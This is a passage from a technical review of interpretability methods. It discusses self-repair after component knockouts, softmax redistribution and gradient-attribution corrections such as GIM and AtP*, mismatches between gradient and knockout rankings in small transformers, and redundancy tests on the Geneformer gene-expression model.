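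The behaviour of intact models also fits successive refinement. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many times a layer's output clearly opposed the previous layer's output. The count averaged 12.4 at line breaks and 7.6 at the token "sustainability". It was also high at numbers, dates and punctuation. On long texts, it rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding context.

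The meaning or function of these tokens depends heavily on context, so later layers might be revising earlier predictions as they incorporate more of the text. But Patrawala and colleagues did not test the hypothesis's central claim, that these revisions improve the predictions.

Rushing and Nanda also give reasons to doubt that refinement is the general rule. Their impression from informal observation was that models do not compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads. Many tasks also require steps in a fixed order. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads can't steer attention away from the repeated name until earlier heads have identified it. Removing a head from such a sequence should disrupt later steps unless another head can do the same step early enough. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some steps are too basic, or too complex, for a model to repeat in several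 layers.

Refinement is therefore most plausible near the end of the network, where several heads can add to the same answer. It could explain why backup heads start to copy a name, but it isn't needed to explain the self-repair that comes from normalisation or from a neuron that erases less because it receives a weaker signal. Each side of the dispute may be right about different parts of the self-repair measured in knockout experiments.

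### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from damage to the prompt rather than to the network. They trained small transformers without MLP layers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers replaced. Their ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong, although it had seen only correct sequences in training.

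A model can thus tolerate a kind of damage that was absent from its training, which makes it less puzzling that models also tolerate knockouts. But the comparison is limited because Garg and Beck trained their models with dropout, which does some random damage inside the network. A number sequence also repeats its rule at every step, so the correct numbers may be enough to work out the answer. The model could recover by using this redundancy in the input, without any spare components.

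In one experiment, Garg and Beck combined the two kinds of damage by disabling four, six or all eight heads in a single layer while the ten-layer model processed corrupted sequences. Accuracy stayed close to what it had been with those heads working. They conclude that recovery does not depend on particular heads in any one layer.

Garg and Beck disabled a head by making it attend equally to all the tokens up to that point, so it still passed on an average of those tokens' information. They averaged their result over layers, which could hide a large loss in one of them. They call recovery from corrupted inputs "related but distinct" from self-repair after a knockout. Their results don't show whether self-repair is an artefact of knockouts or a consequence of refinement.

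### Partial repair and circuit searches

Self-repair could cause researchers who search for circuits by knockout to miss important components. Rushing and Nanda think this danger is limited, because researchers only need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not measure its exact effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if the model repairs much of the loss. For example, if researchers keep every head whose removal has an effect of at least 0.1, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 still qualifies after 60% repair, because removing it has a net effect of 0.2.

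This argument assumes that the amount of repair is similar across heads. Suppose the model repairs 90% of the loss from removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5, but none of the loss from removing a head with a direct effect of 0.15. The search would discard the stronger head, because removing it has a net effect of only 0.05, and keep the weaker one. Rushing and Nanda accept that uneven repair can cause mistakes about borderline components, but here it would exclude the main one. Their results for head 20.14 suggest that the model may repair nearly all of the loss from removing a head with a large direct effect, even on ordinary text.

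They also acknowledge that repair may be complete, or may overshoot, on narrow tasks. This is a serious exception because circuit searches usually study narrow tasks. In the name task, for example, the model still preferred the right name by almost the same margin after Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. So even though repair is usually partial on ordinary text, a search on a particular task may still miss the main components.

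Nor does partial repair help a search find a silent backup, because removing the backup alone changes nothing, however incomplete the repair is.

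## Attention weights that redistribute after a knockout

In the cases so far, components after the removed one or the final normalisation compensated for the removal, but compensation can also come from the arithmetic inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method, GIM, adjusts gradient scores to account for the effect, and they first titled the paper after it.

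### Two positions with the same content

An attention head computes a score a_j for each position j by multiplying the current token's query vector with position j's key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

s_j = exp(a_j) ÷ sum of exp(a_k) over all positions k,

and the head's output is the sum of the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always add up to 1, so lowering one score raises all the other weights.

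Suppose a head gives three positions the weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The first two carry the same content, such as the name needed for the answer, and the third carries something else. The output then contains 0.90 of the name. If we lower the first score until its weight is zero, the other two weights grow in proportion, to 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.818 and 0.10 ÷ 0.55 = 0.182. The output still contains 0.818 of the name, so the loss is 0.08 instead of the 0.45 it would be if the weights did not redistribute. Removing both scores loses the full 0.90. The two positions therefore form an OR gate, like the duplicates in the toy systems.

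Redistribution affects knockouts of the earlier components that determine where the head attends. For example, a component that makes the first position's key match the query could look almost irrelevant, because without it the head copies the name from the second position. Redistribution doesn't affect a knockout of the whole head, which removes everything the head copies.

### Why the gradient is small too

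Let z be the answer's logit and g_j its slope with respect to the weight s_j. Edin and colleagues show that the slope with respect to the score is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × sum over k of s_k × (g_j − g_k).

In the example, let g be 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third. The slope for the first score is 0.45 × (0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.045, even though the slope for its weight is 1. Raising the first score increases the first weight, but most of that increase is taken from the weight on the second position, which has the same content. The slope approaches zero as the weight on positions with different content approaches zero.

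In the toy backup system, component A had a high gradient score but a low knockout effect, and the disagreement suggested that something had compensated. Here both measures are low, so a researcher who used one to check the other would find that they agree and might dismiss both positions, even though the head needs at least one of them to supply the name.

### Three changes to the backward pass

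GIM stands for Gradient Interaction Modifications. It runs the model normally, then changes how gradients pass back from the output to earlier components.

To address attention self-repair, Edin and colleagues recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing all the scores by T = 2 before applying the function. This flattens the example's weights from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to about 0.405, 0.405 and 0.191. The third position, which carries different content, now has more weight, so the differences g_j − g_k count for more. With the flatter weights, the formula gives a slope of 0.077 instead of 0.045.

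Edin and colleagues chose this change by experiment, but the example suggests why it works. Dividing the scores by 2 halves the gaps between them, which puts the calculation halfway between the actual weights and equal weights. The slope at this midpoint is a good guide to what happens when several scores fall together. Lowering the first two scores to the level of the third would make all three weights 1/3 and remove 0.233 of the name. The ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 0.135 and the flattened one predicts 0.232, though the match won't always be this close.

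GIM also holds the scaling factor of every normalisation layer constant in the backward pass, so that repair by normalisation doesn't lower a component's score.

GIM's remaining change corrects an overestimate. Suppose an input X = 3 feeds both a query (4X = 12) and a key (5X = 15). Their product is 180, so setting X to zero would reduce it by 180. But the gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient times input gives 360, twice the true change. GIM therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same input: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two factors inside gated MLP layers. Edin and colleagues admit this is crude, because a component may feed the query much more than the key.

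### Results on language models

To test whether attention self-repair occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues searched seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took the attention patterns that mattered most to the output and kept those in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and all such positions had nearly the same slope g. Every input contained such cases, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

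This confirms that the mechanism operates in real models. It doesn't show how common the mechanism is, because the search selected cases where the formula predicts it, and the counts come from models and texts of very different sizes.

Edin and colleagues then tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits. The tasks were the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, replaces the values carried by the rest with values from an altered prompt, and measures what fraction of the model's logit difference remains, scaled so that an empty circuit gets 0 and the whole model gets 1. The main score averages this fraction over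 circuits of different sizes.

| Method | Average over 11 settings | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| EAP-IG (gradients averaged between two inputs) | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP (ordinary gradient) | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EActP (exact knockout of each connection) | not run | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
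| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

A score above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the intact model does, because they leave out connections that work against that answer. The benchmark's other score measures how far the circuits are from reproducing the model, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG tie at 0.07 on this score, and the ordinary gradient is close behind at 0.08. This score ranks connections by absolute size, so GIM's advantage may lie mostly in telling helpful connections from harmful ones, as Edin and colleagues suggest. They also object that the score penalises a method for correctly finding harmful connections.

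It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting attention self-repair. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately only on a related problem, ranking the tokens of a text by their influence on the model's output. On a fact-checking dataset, removing the tokens that GIM ranked highest reduced the output of Llama-3.2 3B by 75% on average. The reduction was 76% without the softmax change, 61% without the frozen normalisation, and 38% without the halving. The softmax change made a clear difference for some models and datasets, but in most cases dropping it weakened the results much less than dropping either of the others. GIM's high scores are therefore weak evidence that attention self-repair is a major source of error in gradient scores.

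RelP, another modified backward pass, also did well on the benchmark when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it instead of ordinary gradients to rank connections.

### Saturation and cancellation in AtP\*

In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already corrected gradient scores for two other problems. They wanted a quick way to shortlist components for exact knockouts, because a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They concentrated on false negatives, which are components with a large knockout effect but a small gradient score, because these would be left off the shortlist and never tested. The exact knockouts would reveal any component that had scored too high.

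Saturated attention is one reason a gradient can underestimate the effect of replacing a key. When one score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1, and small changes to the score hardly affect the weight. With only two positions and a gap of 6 between their scores, the larger weight is 0.998 and its slope with respect to its score is about 0.0025. If a replacement key lowers that score by 8, the weight should fall by 0.02 according to the gradient, but it actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12.

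Kramár and colleagues' correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the replacement query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after it:

estimated change in m = sum over positions of (new weight − old weight) × slope of m with respect to that weight.

For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

The correction makes the gradient score agree with a single knockout, so the score still includes the effect of attention self-repair. In the three-position example, removing the first score changes the weights by −0.45, +0.368 and +0.082. Multiplying these changes by the slopes 1, 1 and 0 and adding the results gives −0.082, the same small loss as in the knockout. GIM, by contrast, is meant to estimate the effect of several removals at once.

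The other cause of false negatives is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose removing a component directly lowers the answer's logit by 1.00, and later layers restore 0.90. The total effect is −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the restored amount by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of the true value. Gradient scores are therefore particularly unreliable for components that later layers largely compensate for.

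To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues calculate the score once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which is equivalent to freezing the layer at its normal output. They then average the absolute values. If a single later layer does all the compensating, blocking it raises the estimate from 0.01 to 1.00, and the average across a 24-layer model is about 0.05. This is half the true effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to shortlist the component.

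They tested both corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The ordinary gradient found the most important components with fewer runs than the non-gradient alternatives, and the corrected version, AtP\*, did better than the ordinary gradient. On a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, the softmax correction produced most of the improvement for attention heads in the largest model.

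Blocking layers improved the estimates for a few neurons whose gradient estimates were far too low. In the three largest cases, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two values fit the explanation that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, blocking layers helped less, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

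*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes.

### What to judge a score against

Kramár and colleagues count a gradient score as correct if it matches the effect of a single knockout. They acknowledge that compensation by later layers can make this effect misleadingly small, so they may miss some false negatives in their tests. But they see little need for a fast estimate of the direct effect, because computing it exactly already takes little compute and it is zero for components that only supply intermediate results.

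*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses single removal as its standard. The study measures how individual words influence BERT, an older language model, in classifying film reviews by removing one word at a time and recording the change in the output, a procedure called leave-one-out. It then compares the results with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs by working backwards through the network. AttnLRP passes credit back through the softmax, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants.

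On short reviews (SST), the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. You et al. conclude that the softmax step is a major source of error. On longer reviews (IMDB), however, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. Edin et al. object to treating attention weights as constants because this may discard crucial information about why the model attends where it does.

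You and colleagues prefer leave-one-out because it depends only on what a network computes, not on how its calculations are arranged. To calculate 2 × 3 × 4, a network can start with either 2 × 3 or 3 × 4. AttnLRP halves the credit at each multiplication, so the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 in the first case and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any one to zero makes the product zero. GIM also halves credit at multiplications, so the same criticism applies. But a joint knockout doesn't depend on the arrangement either, so this argument doesn't favour single removal over joint removal.

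Leave-one-out also has the weakness that Edin et al. describe. You et al. remove a word by masking it, which sets its attention weight to zero, and the softmax redistributes that weight among the other words. If two words carry the same content, each can therefore look unimportant.

Results from You and colleagues suggest that this matters. They also removed words cumulatively, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The larger the difference between the two outcomes, the better the ranking separates words that matter from words that don't. On the short reviews, the difference was 0.78 for leave-one-out, 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.83 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews, it was 3.14, 6.75 and 6.36. Leave-one-out had the smallest difference on both datasets, by a wide margin on the longer reviews, which are more likely to repeat the same opinion in different words.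 Redundancy would explain this, but You and colleagues did not test for it, and removing many words also produces inputs unlike normal text.

The circuit benchmark also removes many parts at once, and it provides similar evidence. Exact single knockouts scored slightly higher than GIM, a gradient estimate, on the name task in GPT-2 small, but much lower in both Qwen settings. Gaps this large suggest that the effect of removing a single part is not the right standard for finding circuits.

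The choice of standard can even determine whether a result counts as an error. Kramár and colleagues also estimated each component's importance by removing random sets of components and comparing the sets that included it with those that didn't. They show that if each component has a probability p of being in a set, the estimate equals the single-knockout effect plus an extra term, which they call a bias: p times the component's interactions with the others. For one of the duplicates in the toy systems, the single-knockout effect is 0 and the interaction is 2.5, so with p = 0.1 the estimate is 0.25, and only the term they call a bias shows that the duplicate matters.

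Edin and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on which scores an intervention would change. A component that feeds only one position's key changes only that position's score. If another position can supply the same content, the small knockout effect correctly predicts what the model will do without that component. A component that feeds the query can change all the scores together, so knocking it out alone produces a joint effect. It is hard to tell which later scores a component in an early layer will change, because the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that all interacting scores always change together, which Edin and colleagues call naive and expect to be wrong for some inputs and models.

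## Gradient and knockout rankings in small transformers trained to reverse and sort

In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) ranked every component of 20 small transformers, once by gradient and once by single knockout, to see how far the two rankings agree. In a revised version, Ye also removed components in pairs, which can show whether a component with a high gradient and a weak knockout effect was useless or replaceable.

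### Two tasks and two rankings

Ten of the networks learned to reverse a sequence of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and ten learned to sort one. Each network has 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP in each of its four layers. The ten networks for a task differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Ye trained them on sequences of three to seven numbers, stopping at 90% accuracy or after 15,000 steps. Ye then tested each network on longer sequences, picking a length between 8 and 11 at which it got 20% to 75% of them completely right, so that accuracy had room to fall.

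Ye measured a component's causal importance by replacing its output with that output's average over the longer sequences and recording the drop in accuracy. For the gradient measure, Ye used the overall size of the slope of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to the component's weights, averaged over 50 batches of longer sequences. For an attention head, Ye counted only the value weights. This measure differs from the gradient attribution in earlier sections.

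A weight gradient does not account for how much the component currently contributes. Suppose a component multiplies an input of 2 by a weight w, and the loss changes by 3 for every unit of output. The gradient with respect to w is 2 × 3 = 6, whatever w is. If w is 0.1, the output is 0.2 and removing the component changes the loss by 0.6. If w is 2, the output is 4 and removing the component changes the loss by 12. Gradient times activation would give the two cases different scores. Ye acknowledges that the weight gradient measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, and chose it because engineers often use it to decide what to prune.

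### How well the rankings agree

Ye compared the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the components in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the revised version, the correlation averages 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, and falls to −0.18 in a single network. An earlier version gave similar correlations but very different results for removing two components together:

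| Measurement | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, reversal | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average correlation, sorting | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Lowest correlation in one network | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy lost without two undervalued components, reversal | 35.0 points (one network) | 36.4 points (average of nine) |
| Accuracy lost without two undervalued components, sorting | 32.0 points (one network) | 13.9 points |
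| Accuracy lost without two overvalued components, sorting | −3.5 points, a gain (one network) | 25.4 points |

Ye concludes that gradients become less reliable as tasks become more complex. Two tasks are too few to establish that, since reversal and sorting differ in more than complexity.

The negative correlations are weak evidence that the rankings are ever opposed. With 20 components, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance. In the earlier version, the standard deviation among the sorting networks was 0.24, so chance could account for most of the variation between them. The averages over ten networks are more reliable, and the gap between the two tasks is too wide to come from this kind of chance variation.

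A faulty knockout would also lower the correlation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes existing code for GPT-2 small that was meant to remove one attention head but instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The faulty code's ranking of the model's 144 heads had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the ranking from correct knockouts, and the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. The correct ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between two halves of the data.

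### Overvalued and undervalued components

Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by knockout, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. "Overvalued" and "undervalued" are plainer and more accurate terms, since an undervalued component may rank last by gradient and only fourteenth by knockout, which doesn't make it especially important.

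In the earlier version, the sorting networks had 36 overvalued and 33 undervalued components in total, compared with 17 and 7 for the reversal networks. Two unrelated rankings of 20 components would produce about five of each per network, or about 52 of each over ten networks, so the labels alone don't identify a special kind of component.

Their position in the network is more informative. In the sorting networks, 23 of the 36 overvalued components were heads in layer 1 (the second layer), while the undervalued ones were mostly in the last two layers. Ye suggests that early components extract general features and collect gradient from every position in the sequence, while later ones carry out specific steps that produce a weaker gradient. Ye argues that depth can't be the whole explanation, because in the reversal networks some late components were overvalued and some early ones undervalued.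 Ye did not test what any of these components compute.

### Removing two overvalued components together

In the earlier version, Ye interpreted the overvalued components as either noise left over from training or shortcuts that work only on familiar lengths. Some of the evidence came from removing these components from nine sorting networks and testing the networks on sequences of familiar length. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average but rose in five of the networks. Only one network lost more than 6 points. It lost 39, while the other eight gained 1.6 on average. Ye nonetheless describes two distinct groups of networks, one that tolerates the removal and one that collapses.

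The revised version contains evidence against the idea that these components do nothing. Ye reports that removing two of them together does 14 times the damage predicted from the single removals. That prediction is the average loss from removing one component, not the sum of the two losses. If removing either component alone caused a loss of 2 points, the joint loss would be 28 points, whereas two independent losses would add up to 4. The joint loss is therefore seven times the sum, which is still a large positive interaction between the two components.

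Redundancy would produce this pattern, as it does for the duplicates in the toy systems. The high gradient scores would then have been partly right, since the components that received them matter as a pair. On sorting, knocking out the overvalued pair caused a larger drop than knocking out the undervalued pair, 25.4 points against 13.9, although Ye had chosen the undervalued components because they ranked higher by knockout than by gradient.

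Redundancy is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't explain why the gradients were high. The toy duplicates were redundant too, and their gradients were zero. A weight gradient might be high for an unrelated reason, such as a large input, and the component could still be redundant. The joint result shows that the pair matters, but it doesn't show that this is why the gradient was high.

Measuring accuracy can also make independent contributions look redundant. Suppose the correct number's logit is 3 higher than the next highest, and two components each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing one component reduces the lead to 1, which leaves the answer right, while removing both reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The components' effects on the lead simply add up, but accuracy falls only when both are knocked out. The sequence lengths Ye chose keep a network's overall accuracy away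 from 100%, but each sequence is still scored only as right or wrong.

Huang recommends using the logarithm of the right answer's probability instead of accuracy, because it changes even when the damage is too small to alter the top choice. On a copying task that GPT-2 small gets right 99.5% of the time, this measure detected effects of single heads that accuracy could have missed. It also helps when accuracy falls to 0%, as it did in two of Ye's networks, because accuracy then can't distinguish a removal that did just enough damage to ruin every answer from one that did far more.

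Ye's selection of components probably inflates the ratio too. Components labelled overvalued tend to be those whose single knockout happened to cause little loss on the sequences tested. Some of these losses will be underestimates, and dividing by a number that is too small makes the joint loss look too large by comparison. Choosing the pairs on one set of sequences and measuring their losses on another would remove this bias.

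### What random pairs would show

The damage may have little to do with the two components doing the same work. Later layers take their input from the early ones, so removing two early heads could leave the rest of the network with input it cannot use. In a network this small, two components are also a tenth of the total.

Huang's results show that removing early components can cause general damage. In GPT-2 small, four of the five heads whose removal hurt copying most were in the first two layers. On sequences not used to choose them, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412. The five heads therefore matter more than their layers alone would predict.

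But about two thirds of that loss also appeared when Huang removed the same heads during arithmetic, which GPT-2 small always gets wrong. The extra loss on copying was not clearly larger than the extra loss from removing random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Much of the effect could be general disruption. Huang removed the heads by setting them to zero, which may have added to the damage.

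Huang's comparison groups are averages of single-head effects, so they don't measure the effect of removing several random heads together. A control for Ye's result would need to remove the heads together. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses this design. It removes increasingly large groups of selected heads, up to half the heads in a model, and compares each group with random groups of the same size.

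Ye doesn't report results for random groups, although 20 components form only 190 pairs, few enough to test them all. If removing random pairs from the early layers caused a similar loss, the result would mostly reflect the network's dependence on those layers. A stricter test would use pairs of components that have equally small effects when removed alone, but low gradients. If removing those pairs did little damage, the gradient would provide information that single knockouts don't.

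One result suggests that random pairs would have less effect. When Gong and colleagues removed random sets of eleven heads from GPT-2 small, the joint loss was close to the sum of the single losses. However, that model has 144 heads rather than 16, and they measured the loss in logits, which avoids the problem with accuracy.

### Low gradient and high knockout effect

Undervalued components have the opposite mismatch, because the gradient understates their importance. On reversal, removing two of them lowered accuracy on longer sequences by 36.4 percentage points, with a spread of 22.8 points across the nine networks, so the effect in any one network is hard to predict. Redundancy does not explain this mismatch, since the drop in accuracy shows that the rest of the network did not make up for the loss.

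The simplest reason a gradient can be too small is a flat slope. Saturated attention weights, for example, barely respond to a small change but can respond strongly to a large one. In Pythia-12B, on the Barcelona prompt, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys that ranked far lower by gradient than by exact knockout, often where the replacement changed the attention weights considerably. A gradient can also be too small because a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

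Ye's two measures may also disagree because they depend on different sequences. With the usual loss, a sequence that the network gets right with high confidence adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the gradient score mostly reflects sequences that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. A knockout can lower accuracy only on sequences that the network previously got right. A component that supports the confident answers could therefore have a low gradient score and a large knockout effect.

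Mismatched rankings also occur in larger networks and with measures other than weight gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares gradient attribution with exact replacement in pretrained models, using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of components in the same order. On factual prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M, where the rankings agreed on about two thirds of the pairs, to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B, where they agreed on 86%.

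Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, a previous-token head in the circuit for the name task, is one of the misranked components. It ranks seventh by its true effect but 27th by gradient, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. A search that kept the top 20 heads by gradient would miss it.

The study traces most such errors to the way the rest of the network responds to a change. For a change δ in a component's output,

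true effect = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + a remainder,

where the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. (For a vector, the last two products become sums over its entries.) Gradient attribution keeps only the first term. For head 4.11, the second term was about 1.3 times as large as the first, and including it moved the head up to twelfth place.

The relevant curvature is that of the whole path from the component to the output. In three models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Researchers therefore can't tell which neurons have unreliable gradients from their activation functions alone.

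## Redundant or unused: a gene-expression model and a heart-ultrasound model

When removing a component has little effect, another component may have taken over, or the model may never have used the removed one. Research from 2026 on models for gene activity and heart ultrasounds shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart.

Researchers can find information in a network if a probe, or a comparison with known facts, recovers it from the activations. The network uses the information if changing it can alter the output, even if only when other sources of the same information are missing. The information is necessary if removing it alone alters the output. In the toy systems, the network uses both duplicates but needs neither one alone. Researchers can also find the unused copy's value, but it never affects the output. A single knockout tests only necessity, so researchers also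 need evidence that the network uses a component before they call it redundant.

### Attention heads that match known gene regulation

Geneformer is a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of single cells. Its input lists a cell's genes from most to least active, and it predicts genes hidden from the list. Some researchers treat a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this idea on a version with 324 attention heads, 18 in each of 18 layers.

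Kendiukhov first compared each head's attention weights with TRRUST, a database of known regulatory pairs. AUROC measured the match as the probability that a known pair scores higher than a pair not known to be regulatory, so 0.5 is chance. The heads averaged 0.58, and the best five reached 0.70 to 0.75. Some heads therefore contain information about gene regulation.

The next test used experiments in which biologists had silenced genes one at a time in a human cell line and recorded which other genes changed in activity. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by attention weight and checked whether the genes whose activity had changed ranked higher. The average AUROC was 0.704.

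Kendiukhov then set groups of heads to zero and recalculated this score. The table shows the main ones among the paper's 13 conditions. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Heads removed | Drop in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 best matches with known regulation | −0.0002 | 0.24 |
| 10 best | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| 20 best | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 50 best | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 5 or 10 best by a combined ranking | 0.0000 | none given |
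| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 | none given |
| 5 worst matches | −0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 worst | −0.0030 | 0.05 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 | below 0.00000001 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

Removing the heads that best matched known regulation barely changed the score, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads also had almost no effect, so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn. In an earlier round, three random draws lowered the score by 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0028. Many draws of each size would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

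The exact zeros probably reflect where the score was measured, not redundancy. Kendiukhov calculates the score from attention weights, not from the model's output, and 0.704 is the value reported for the intact model's layer 13. If the score also came from layer 13 in the knockouts, which the paper doesn't state, then removing heads in layer 14 could not have changed it, because information flows only forwards. This would also explain why Kendiukhov found no change at all after removing the MLPs of layers 13 to 15, which all come after layer 13's attention heads. Removing the earlier MLP in layer 8 changed the score by 0.005.

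Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed something inside the model. The post *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a summary of the study for a general audience, explains that this was necessary because removing a head whose output was already close to zero doesn't show whether the model relies on it. But the check can't show that a change could affect the score. Removing the MLPs of layers 13 to 15 caused the largest internal change of the six interventions checked, even though those layers probably come too late in the model to affect the score.

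### Whether the model uses the information

Kendiukhov calls the result "distributed redundancy", meaning that the signal is spread over the whole network and no small group of heads is essential. The paper also concludes that the regulatory heads make no causal contribution to predicting the effects of silencing a gene. These claims differ because a redundant head could contribute if the others were missing, unlike a head that the prediction doesn't use.

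The simpler explanation is that the score never depended on information about regulation. A gene's variance across cells, calculated without a model, predicts which genes will change with an AUROC of 0.881. Combining variance with average activity and the share of cells in which the gene goes undetected raises this to 0.895, and adding the attention weights then lowers it by 0.0004. Some genes may simply be more likely to change, whichever gene the biologists silence. If the attention weights score 0.704 because they partly reflect such general properties, removing the regulatory heads would leave the score intact even if no other head took over.

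General properties may explain much of the match with known regulation. When Kendiukhov statistically removed their influence from the layer 13 attention weights, the AUROC against TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

However, the model does seem to use these heads. In one of the paper's tests, Kendiukhov made heads attend equally to all genes. Doing this to the ten heads that best match known regulation changed the model's output logits about 23 times as much as doing it to ten random heads. The heads are dispensable for Kendiukhov's score, but this test suggests the post is wrong to call them the most dispensable for the model's actual computation.

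A more decisive experiment would measure the model's own output, such as how well it predicts hidden genes that a known regulator controls. It would also remove many more of the heads that carry regulatory information. After Kendiukhov removed the best 50 heads, many of the rest probably still matched known regulation better than chance, since the average over all heads was 0.58.

If the heads are redundant, removing them all together should reduce performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, and putting one head back should restore part of the lost performance. If the model doesn't use the information, neither should happen. But the MLP layers might carry the same information, so a null result would only rule out redundancy among the heads.

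Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the tests lack a decisive positive control, a case where the regulatory structure is known and the tests are shown to recover it. Without one, a null result could come from the method rather than the model.

Kendiukhov did look for interactions between components in scGPT, another model of gene activity, by measuring the gap between the total effect and the sum of the components' separate effects. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap was larger than sampling error could explain, and the median lower bound on its size was 72.5% of the total effect. Single knockouts are thus a poor guide to joint effects in that model. But the measure is the gap's absolute size, so it doesn't show whether the total was larger than the sum, as redundancy predicts, or smaller.

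### Joint effects smaller than the sum

The direction of the gap is known for a different set of knockouts in Geneformer. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features, which are directions in the residual stream, not separate parts of the network. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of 4,608 such directions for each layer and approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of at most 32 of them. Kendiukhov labelled features by the biological process their associated genes take part in, such as cell division. To remove a feature, Kendiukhov subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and recomputed the later layers.

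Kendiukhov measured how removing features from earlier layers changed the features in layer 17, the last layer. For three features A, B and C, the redundancy ratio is

R = |d(ABC)| ÷ (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

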